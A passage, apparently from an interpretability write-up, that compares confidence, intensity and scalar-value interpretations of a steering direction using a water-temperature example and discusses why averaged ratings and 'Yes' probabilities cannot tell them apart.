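| Confidence | Rises gradually | Stays the same |
| Intensity | Stays high once the water is warm | Keeps rising |
| Scalar value | Depends on the temperature | Changes by an amount predictable in advance |

A single trait rating mixes the two outcomes. An average of 60 out of 100 could mean that every continuation describes fairly warm water, or that 60% describe a scalding bath and the rest a cold one. The probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the water is warm has the same problem, since it can rise either because the model's confidence about the temperature is higher or because the temperature is.

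Separate outcomes wouldn't be enough to show that the projection encodes a scalar value. Steering might raise the temperature the model gives because it makes hot-weather vocabulary more likely, as in the example with "warm" and "boiling". The scalar-value reading would still have to predict results correctly for new prompts, as with birth years.
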